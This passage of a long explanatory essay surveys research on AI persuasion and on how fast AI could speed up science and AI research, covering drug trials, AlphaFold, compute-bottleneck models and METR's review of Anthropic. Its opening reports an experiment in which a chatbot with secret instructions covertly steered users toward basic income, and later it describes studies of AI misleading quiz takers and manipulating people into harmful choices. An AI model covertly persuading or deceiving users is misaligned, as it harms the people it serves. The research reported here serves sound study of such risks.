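The covert version had few chances. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject raised, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. The secret instructions increased the share of people who met the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing by that share gives an estimate of the effect on those whom it reached:

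$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.067$$

That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity explains only part of the difference. The covert remarks were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation versus 212 in the open chat. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey.

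Arguing harder would have had drawbacks, since even with this restrained approach, users of the covert version were somewhat more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues had no human persuaders for comparison, so we can't tell from their experiment whether people are near the limit. But it does suggest that a good persuader is often limited more by how much attention people give them than by skill.

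Much of the remaining effect is lost as people forget. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 project, they surveyed participants again 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

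This may help explain why Tadepalli sees no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside studies (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026), although a successful covert campaign would be hard to spot.

### Has the persuasion prediction failed?

The first three experiments don't test the prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which covered only acts against one's self-interest. They measured changes of opinion, which require no sacrifice. The fourth comes only slightly closer, because many people like giving to charity. The share of participants who gave anything was about 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Since nobody could give more than £1, those extra donors can account for at most about 6 pence of the AI's 14.7-pence lead. The rest came from larger gifts by people who were probably willing to give something anyway.

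The reasoning behind the prediction has held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor now seem wrong that people are close to the limit of changing opinions through text, and that human slowness matters little there. Their allowance for people's limited patience doesn't explain the results, because these conversations lasted only about 15 minutes. Their view of skill has more support, since the best debaters matched the AI once it had to work at their speed.

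The closest test of the prediction is a quiz experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. AI and paid human persuaders tried to steer quiz takers towards particular answers, including wrong ones that would cost them money. The AI was more persuasive. But the quiz takers who lost money thought they were choosing the right answer, so the AI had misled them about their interest rather than convinced them to sacrifice it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect, from manipulation, which relies on deceit.

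Fraud works by deceit too, and it makes people act against their own interest every day, so it would be odd to exclude deceit from the prediction. If deceit counts, the quiz is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, though only at small stakes. Two other papers on harmful influence add little to the comparison with people, because neither compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied how AI could steer 233 participants towards harmful financial and emotional choices. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers nine studies with 10,101 participants and compared AI with static information cards.

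The prediction also assumed that people could use teamwork and simple tools, but the debaters and canvassers worked alone. So the prediction as worded has not been refuted, mostly because it has not been properly tested. A team of debaters with prepared material might well close a gap that comes from slow typing, and testing this would be cheap and harmless.

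## Can reasoning replace experiments?

The proofs of 2026 needed no new facts about the physical world, but answering most scientific questions does require them. Collecting those facts can take years, and smarter machines would not speed up science much if it always had to wait for them. But scientists have sometimes had the evidence for a discovery long before anyone saw what it meant. How much AI can speed up science depends on how often that happens and how many of the remaining experiments a better thinker could avoid.

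### Physics from three frames of video

*That Alien Message*, a short story that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2008, makes a very bold case for how much reasoning can learn from little data. On an Earth where Einsteins are common, the stars begin to flicker, one each second, and over a month and a half they transmit a message of about 4.2 million bits. The message is a picture of another universe, and another picture follows every ten years. From a few of them, people work out much of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though it might rank Newton's theory higher.

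Yudkowsky agrees that data limit what anyone can deduce. On average, a new bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. But this limit still allows a lot to be deduced from little data. If a law of physics takes 8,000 bits to write down, then 8,000 perfectly informative bits could single it out from every other law of that length, and one frame from a cheap webcam contains several million bits.

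But a bit is informative only if rival theories predict different values for it. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argues that a video of an apple contains almost no such bits. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that in ten seconds each would move about 1.3 nanometres, roughly a fifty-thousandth of the width of a hair. (titotal's own figure is 13 times smaller because of an arithmetic error that doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times more force. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

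The video shows only that apples accelerate downwards at a constant rate. An enormous unseen mass below the picture would explain this, but so would a camera on an accelerating spaceship, or ground that pulls equally on everything. Astronomers chose between Newton's and Einstein's theories using Mercury's orbit, which departs from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century, and photographs of starlight bending around the Sun during an eclipse. titotal also reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics. The programs that made them contain neither theory of gravity, so anyone who deduced general relativity from the pictures would be wrong about the world they came from.

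One reader objected to treating Newton's theory as the default, since a mind fluent in curved geometry might find Einstein's equations just as simple. That fairly defends Yudkowsky's literal claim, which is only that general relativity would be on the list of candidates. A thinker can add a theory to the list by calculation, but needs evidence to rule out its rivals. Even in Yudkowsky's story, physicists spend ten years after the first picture unable to choose between two kinds of theory. They rule one out only after seeing the first 128 bits of the second picture, about two minutes of flickering.

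A good list of theories is still valuable, because scientists can use it to choose the most revealing measurement to make next. titotal accepts that an AI with the same observations could have worked out the laws of physics much faster than people did.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, coined the word *thinkism* for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), he argues that nobody can cure cancer or extend life just by thinking about existing research. Both require experiments on living things, which take time because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism.

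Kelly was replying to a scenario in which a new AI solves protein folding within hours, orders some proteins from laboratories, and has a working nanomachine two days later. Part of that scenario has proved more accurate than his reply. Twelve years after he wrote it, AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most natural proteins without running any experiments of its own, although nobody has built the nanomachine.

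Simulations can sometimes reduce the need for slow experiments. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, objects that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and that people must then test it in real time. Simulations do leave things out, but they can still predict well. AI weather models omit small, fast motions and still predict next week's weather better than slower physical models do. Testing doesn't always require waiting for new results either, because forecasters can check a model against decades of stored records. Real-time tests are hardest to avoid where no records exist, as with a new molecule that nobody has swallowed.

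### Edison's filaments and Bostrom's Lego

Lee makes a similar argument about engineering in Understanding AI, using the example of Thomas Edison, who experimented with 1,600 materials to find a good filament for the light bulb. Lee asked Bostrom whether an AI trying to build nanomachines would face the same slow trial and error. Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could avoid much of it by choosing, from a huge number of possible designs, one that would work even if some measurements were slightly off, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them.

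The design of antibodies, proteins that bind to a chosen target, shows how much testing a better designer can save. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) reports that 16% of the antibodies that Chai Discovery's AI designed from scratch were hits, which the company calls a hundred times better than earlier computational methods. If each design has an independent 16% chance, the probability that at least one of 20 succeeds is

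$$1 - 0.84^{20} \approx 0.97.$$

If the hit rate were a hundred times lower, the laboratory would have to test about 2,200 designs for the same chance of success. Better design therefore replaces most of the trials in this example, but the laboratory still has to test 20 designs.

Bostrom's strategy has limits, though. Lego bricks click together because the manufacturer controls their dimensions precisely, and a robust design similarly depends on parts whose behaviour someone has already measured. A drug designer also can't choose the body that the molecule has to work in. An antibody might bind perfectly to its target and still do nothing for the patient, because the target has little to do with the disease.

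### What AlphaFold learned from laboratories

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can find the shape by growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays at it, but this can take months or years. For many proteins, the order of the amino acids and the laws of physics determine the shape, so in principle biologists could calculate it without an experiment, but calculating it from physics alone takes far too much computation for most proteins.

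AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough in 2020, works differently:

1. It searches databases for related proteins in other species.
2. It looks for pairs of positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution, which suggests that they touch when the chain folds.
3. A neural network uses these clues to predict the position of each atom, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

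DeepMind trained AlphaFold to predict protein shapes that laboratories had already measured. Those shapes came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists had been filling since 1971 and that held about 170,000 structures by 2020. In a contest that year to predict structures that laboratories had not yet published, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100. A prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as accurate as an experiment. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand times the number of structures in the archive in 2020.

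The measured structures replaced a calculation that nobody had enough computing power to do. AlphaFold is therefore excellent evidence that a machine can learn much more from old experiments than people did, but it doesn't show that a machine could have predicted protein structures without them.

Biologists can now often skip the experiment when they want the shape of a single natural protein. They still need measurements to learn how a protein moves, what it does in a living cell, and how any regions without a fixed shape behave. Newer versions of AlphaFold also predict how proteins bind to other molecules, but chemists check these predictions in the laboratory before relying on them.

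Few fields have anything like the Protein Data Bank, which holds half a century of accurate results in a standard format. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), the biotech writer Derek Lowe says nobody knows how to clean up the data on cells for AI, or even whether that is possible. So biology may need new and better experiments before it can have many more successes like AlphaFold.

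### Why a new drug takes so long

To develop a drug, researchers usually choose a *target*, such as a protein whose activity they want to change, and design a molecule that acts on it. They test the molecule in cells and animals before starting trials in people. The trial figures below come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, and the discovery time comes from *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*.

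| Stage | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 4–5 years | – | Thinking and laboratory work |
| Phase I: safety and dose, in 20–100 people | Several months | About 70% | Giving doses and watching for side effects |
| Phase II: signs of benefit, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Recruiting patients and waiting for results |
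| Phase III: proof of benefit, in 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 25–30% | Recruiting many more patients and waiting again |
| FDA review | Usually 6–10 months | Most | Checking the evidence |

Multiplying the three pass rates gives about 6%, so developers must start trials on about 16 drugs for each one that passes all three phases. Trials also take longer in total than the table suggests, because companies need time to recruit patients and prepare for the next phase. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases and a success rate below 5%.

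AI has not yet shortened drug development across the industry. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, partly because of slow recruitment and longer gaps between trials. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski that the hard part is starting trials at hundreds or thousands of sites, negotiating with each one and enrolling patients. AI could do some of the negotiation and paperwork, but trials would still need willing patients with the right disease.

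### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

*The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises the most widely cited count of AI-discovered drugs, by Jayatunga and colleagues. They count a drug as AI-discovered if AI helped to find the target, design the molecule or identify a new use for an existing drug.

| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Usual success rate |
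|---|---|---|
| I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 40–65% |
| II | 4 of 10 (40%) | 29–40% |
| III | Too few results | 25–30% by the FDA's figures |

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation. Phase I mainly tests the molecule, including whether it is safe and how the body absorbs it. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. AI has become good at designing molecules, but nobody yet knows enough about most diseases to say which targets matter.

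That explanation is plausible, but there are too few trials to support it strongly. With four successes in ten trials, the true Phase II rate could be from about 12% to 74%. In Phase I, the plausible range is 68% to 97%, which is clearly above the usual 40–65% but not clearly above the FDA's 70%. Bender and colleagues, whom *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites, point out that most AI projects have stuck to familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less common anyway.

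Newer data look similar. Roland compared AI projects at small companies with other projects at companies of the same size. In Phase I, 75% of the AI projects succeeded, well above the rate for the others, but in Phase II the two groups had about the same success rate. The financial data company PitchBook is more optimistic, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. PitchBook compares the 40% in Phase II with an industry average of 29%, but the 40% still comes from ten trials.

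If AI-designed drugs did better than ordinary drugs only in Phase I, more would reach Phase III, but more would also fail in Phase II, where failures cost much more than in Phase I. At the success rates in the count, 35 of every 100 AI-designed drugs entering trials would reach Phase III and about 53 would fail in Phase II. Of 100 ordinary drugs, 16 to 26 would reach Phase III and 24 to 39 would fail in Phase II, assuming they also passed Phase II 40% of the time. Boston Consulting Group, in an analysis that ProMarket describes, calls the net effect "positive but modest".

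The best test so far of AI across the whole process is rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the target and design the molecule. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* says this took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years. In a trial of 71 patients, the volume of air that patients could force out of their lungs rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on a placebo. IntuitionLabs reports that the first Phase III patient received the drug on 9 September 2026, in a trial that will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks. AI therefore saved about three years at the start, but testing in people began in 2021 and the largest trial has only just started.

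Takeda's psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, is further along. In June 2026 it beat an approved drug, Sotyktu, in a Phase III trial, as Chu reports in *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*. More than 35% of patients who took zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu. The FDA is expected to decide on the drug in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

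People dispute whether zasocitinib counts as AI-designed, because its designers relied heavily on physics-based simulations. They also chose a well-studied target, the same one Sotyktu acts on, which left less to discover in patients. This is close to the strategy Bostrom described. Even so, approval in 2027 would come about 11 years after the work began, around 2016.

Other AI-designed drugs have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial. The developers of DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, dropped it after Phase I although it seemed safe. As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. That is weak evidence against AI, since even an excellent drug that entered trials in 2021 might not be ready for approval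 yet.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. If a fraction $p$ of the job runs $s$ times faster, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

To use invented numbers, suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with 4 spent on thinking and 8 on laboratory work and waiting for patients. Then $p$ is one third.

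| Speed of thinking | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 years | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 10 years | 1.2 |
| Ten times as fast | 8.4 years | 1.43 |
| Infinitely fast | 8 years | 1.5 |

Raising the speedup from tenfold to infinite saves only another five months. For the whole job to go ten times faster, at least 90% of the original time must be spent on work that can be sped up. The same law applies to AI companies, whose researchers often wait for experiments to finish running on computers.

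### How better thinking can shorten the waiting

Amdahl's law assumes that the steps stay the same, but a better thinker might need fewer of them. Suppose the company in the example tries drugs one at a time and succeeds only with the third, after 36 years. A company that chose the right target the first time and did its thinking instantly would need only 8 years, a speed-up of 4.5 rather than 1.5.

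A company could also test all three drugs at once and have the successful one after 12 years, without better reasoning. But this would cost more each year, and it works only if the third attempt doesn't depend on lessons from the first two. Running experiments in parallel mainly increases how many drugs arrive each year, and it can't shorten a series in which each experiment depends on the results of the one before.

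Better drugs can also need smaller trials. Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of statistical significance. The number of patients in each group must be about

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the drug's average effect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of patients' results. If the effect is a tenth of a standard deviation, each group needs about 1,600 patients. If it is half a standard deviation, 64 are enough. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need a lot of data to see whether they work at all. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, partly because the vaccines worked so well.

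Trials also have to find side effects, which limits how small they can be. If a drug seriously harms one patient in a thousand, a trial needs about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Even a drug that works well needs a trial that large, unless researchers can predict the harm another way. The COVID trials got results quickly partly because the virus was spreading fast, so many people in the placebo groups soon fell ill. A trial for a disease that develops slowly takes longer, however few patients it needs.

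Faster measurements could reduce some of the waiting. Testing whether a drug slows ageing could take decades if researchers waited to see how long people lived. Amodei hopes for reliable *biomarkers*, measurements such as blood tests that would show the effect much sooner, and for cell and animal experiments that better predict what happens in people. Researchers must first show that a biomarker predicts the outcome they care about, but they could do this without waiting decades by using stored blood samples from people whose later health is known. A harder problem is that a drug may improve the biomarker without improving anyone's health. Only a trial that follows patients to the real outcome can fully rule this out.

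### What automated laboratories have shown

Robots can speed up laboratory work. In 2025, a group at North Carolina State University described an automated laboratory that makes tiny crystals called quantum dots. Earlier systems mixed chemicals, waited for the reaction to finish and then measured the result. The new one keeps chemicals flowing through a tube, changes the mixture continuously and measures it every half second, so it collects at least ten times as much data in the same time. Better experimental design removed waiting that had seemed unavoidable.

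AI can also choose the experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way of making proteins outside living cells. The model designed a batch of mixtures, the robots made and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. In six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut production costs by 40% compared with the best earlier method. The result applies to a single protein, and people still had to prepare and load the materials.

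Testing thousands of mixtures per round in only six rounds shows what parallel experiments can do. It worked because each round was short and the robots could measure the amount of protein cheaply and reliably, so the laboratory served as a verifier. If each round had tested whether a compound lengthens the lives of mice, six rounds would have taken more than a decade. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* identifies the rate at which laboratories can run experiments as the most likely limit on automated research in medicine, robotics and computer chips. Robots can raise that rate a great deal for quick tests, but much less for tests that consist mostly of waiting for an animal or a patient to change.

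### Amodei's tenfold estimate

Amodei thinks sufficiently powerful AI could make biology and medicine advance about ten times faster. He has in mind millions of copies of a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners, which would run laboratories as well as analyse data. He lists five factors that would hold them back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
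- **The need for data.** Biologists often have plenty of data, but too little that isolates one effect from thousands of others.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, or so tangled that changing one part has unpredictable effects.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and institutions slow things down, as they did for nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** For example, nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

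He expects AI to find ways round many of these limits over time, though not the physical laws. He estimates that it could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because researchers would still have to repeat some experiments several times to learn things they could not deduce.

Amodei bases the estimate on an argument about a few major discoveries, mostly new tools and techniques. He thinks about one such discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searches. Many could also have been made sooner. His main example is CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see how they could use it to edit genes.

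The CRISPR example supports his argument less than he suggests. In the 1980s, biologists had seen only some odd repeated stretches of DNA. They could not work out what the repeats were for until other scientists had sequenced enough viruses to show, in 2005, that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA. So part of the 25-year delay came from missing facts. Money and equipment may also partly explain why the same scientists make several major discoveries, since one major discovery makes the next easier to fund. Still, researchers had the viral matches for seven years before they showed that CRISPR could cut any DNA they chose, and more or better scientists could probably have shortened that gap.

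Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of the essay but predicts that human failings and legal limits will slow progress more than Amodei expects. The lengthening development times that Roland reports fit this view, though they can't refute Amodei's estimate, which is about much more powerful AI. Amodei replies that medicine has a better record than most fields of adopting new technology, because doctors and patients generally use drugs that work.

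A tenfold speed-up is easier to believe for laboratory tools than for treatments. Researchers can test a new gene-editing method on cells within weeks, so better ideas and more robots would both help. Amodei also suggests that a drug could go from start to finish in about a year. That might be possible for a vaccine against a fast-spreading virus, but rentosertib's Phase III trial alone will follow each patient for 52 weeks. To speed up treatments for slow diseases tenfold, AI would have to make most of the long trials unnecessary, mainly by predicting which targets matter. If it learns to predict them, the success rate in Phase II should rise well above 40%, and a few dozen more completed trials would be enough to detect a large increase.

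## Is AI research limited by computation, ideas or data?

AI researchers depend on experiments too, but they don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. Their experiments are mostly training runs on computer chips, so a shortage of experiments is largely a shortage of compute. If AI systems take over more of this research, each improvement they make to AI also makes them better researchers. Better AI might then overcome limits in other fields sooner, for example by predicting which drug targets matter.

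In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI improves AI software, and this accelerates AI progress without more hardware. Doing this without more hardware is difficult because a company could run ever more AI researchers but have no more chips for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates five inputs that could run short: human labour for the parts of research that AI can't do, compute for experiments, compute for running the AI researchers, compute for training new models, and data. The three uses of compute compete for the same chips.

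### What unlimited researchers could achieve

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) production function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the researcher Tom Davidson, applies it to AI research. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

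- $Y$ is the speed of AI software progress.
- $K$ is the compute available for research.
- $L$ is the amount of thinking that goes into research, by people or by AI.
- $\rho$ sets how well one input can replace the other.

Today's values of $Y$, $K$ and $L$ all count as 1. Now keep compute at 1 and let the number of AI researchers grow without limit. If $\rho$ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero, and the speed approaches a ceiling of

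$$Y_{\max} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/\rho} = 2^{-1/\rho}.$$

At $\rho = -0.2$, for example, the ceiling is $2^5 = 32$.

| $\rho$ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the research labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

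The *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. When it is below 1, adding labour alone can't raise progress past a ceiling. At 0.5, that ceiling is 2, and ten times the labour already brings progress close to it, so further hires add very little without more chips. At 1, the formula becomes $\sqrt{KL}$, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function, and more labour always helps.

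With ten times the labour, an elasticity of 0.83 gives almost the same research speed as an elasticity of 1. The speeds differ much only when labour has grown a thousandfold or more. So even an accurate record of the early stages of automated research might not be enough to tell whether research speed has a ceiling.

### Are AI companies like factories?

Nobody has a good direct measurement of $\rho$ for AI research, so Epoch AI relied on evidence from the rest of the economy. One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. That implies a $\rho$ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6, and Epoch AI concluded that a software explosion would end before software became ten times more efficient. Davidson mentions other economic estimates of $\rho$, ranging from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

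Davidson thinks these estimates are a poor guide. They typically come from situations where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as their company's best one, rather than its median one. The median answer was six times.

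Estimates over longer periods also tend to put $\rho$ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones suggests this is because firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers may have nowhere to put them, but in ten years it can rebuild its production line around them. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI researchers to reorganise their work in days or weeks.

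Davidson also objects that research is limited by the number of experiments, rather than by compute itself. If a better algorithm trains an equally capable model with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that these grow as the models do. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell sharply over the past ten years, yet algorithms kept improving.

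That reply is weaker than it seems because total compute grew enormously over those ten years, so we can't tell from them how well research would have gone with a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the measured gain from software may come from a handful of "scale-dependent" changes, which help more when a company trains with more compute. If so, some of the gain credited to software came from the growth in compute.

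Davidson puts more weight on another argument, that the implied ceilings are implausibly low. After talking to AI researchers, he finds it hard to believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold. They could invent much better ideas, design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the failing ones early. These options are real, and most have no equivalent in a washing machine factory. But $\rho$ and the ceiling are the same quantity in two forms, so his view of the ceiling is more a guess about $\rho$ than independent evidence. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe the ceiling is low.

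One of his illustrations fails when hardware is fixed. He says enough AI researchers could, in principle, do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so thinking can replace compute completely. He knows this is impractical, but it also wouldn't save any compute, because an AI's thinking runs on chips and would use far more of them than doing the arithmetic directly.

Davidson guesses that $\rho$ lies between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI companies could raise effective compute for training 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. At the growth rate of tenfold a year that Genewein and colleagues estimate, an increase that large would take five years. Davidson calls the piece a rough research note.

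### Better researchers against harder problems

Unlimited speed is not enough for an explosion, because the easiest discoveries usually come first. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this with

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F^{\lambda},$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms, $\dot{A}$ is how fast it improves, and $F$ is research effort, which comes from the CES function. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\phi$ sets how past progress affects further progress, and $\theta$ is a constant. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

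$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \theta A^{\phi-1}F^{\lambda}.$$

If $\phi$ is below 1, the growth rate falls as algorithms improve, unless research effort rises fast enough to compensate. In the model, AI can do everything a human researcher can, and better algorithms let the same chips run more copies. The amount of AI labour therefore grows in proportion to $A$. How much that raises $F$ depends on the elasticity of substitution. Here is what happens in the long run with invented values of $\phi = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 1$:

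| Elasticity | Research effort | Time for each doubling of $A$, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Levels off | 62% longer |
| Exactly 1 | Grows as $\sqrt{A}$ | 15% longer |
| Above 1 | Grows as $A$ | 19% shorter |

Only the last row describes an explosion. An elasticity of exactly 1 could also produce one with other values of $\phi$ and $\lambda$. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires $\phi$ to be greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

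### One spending record, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from what AI companies bought. If chips become cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should buy a lot more compute per employee. They assembled 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Then they fitted

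$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma\ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant},$$

where $H$ is the number of employees, $w$ is the average wage and $r$ is the price of compute.

This gave an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that when the price of compute halved relative to wages, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. By this estimate, compute and researchers are close substitutes, and an explosion is possible.

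They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated by dividing its research compute by the compute used to train its main models. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

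The answers differ because a single calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because models grew so fast. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their money on chips. If compute is priced per calculation, they spent a larger share on something that was getting cheaper, which means they were using it to replace other things. If it is priced per experiment, the share rose even though the price was rising, so companies probably couldn't do without it.

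Neither estimate deserves much trust. AI companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although the second estimate is supposed to show how companies choose that number. The first estimate uses better data, but companies may have bought more chips because they learned from scaling laws what the chips could do, and the calculation would wrongly attribute those purchases to the fall in price. If the first estimate were correct, adding the size of the main models to the calculation shouldn't have changed the result, but it changed the result completely.

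### What METR measured at Anthropic

In 2026 the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of the company's employees. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

METR analysed Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The index mostly covers well-specified tasks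 with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to progress on messier work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check METR's conclusion about what limits the research.

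If AI doubled the overall pace, it must have increased research labour much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps:

1. AI capability grows through both more training compute and better software. If the two contributed equally before and only software sped up, software progress must have tripled for the total to double. If software had contributed two thirds, it must have sped up 2.5 times.
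2. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of 2 to 3.
3. In a Cobb–Douglas model with equal weights, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold speed-up therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.
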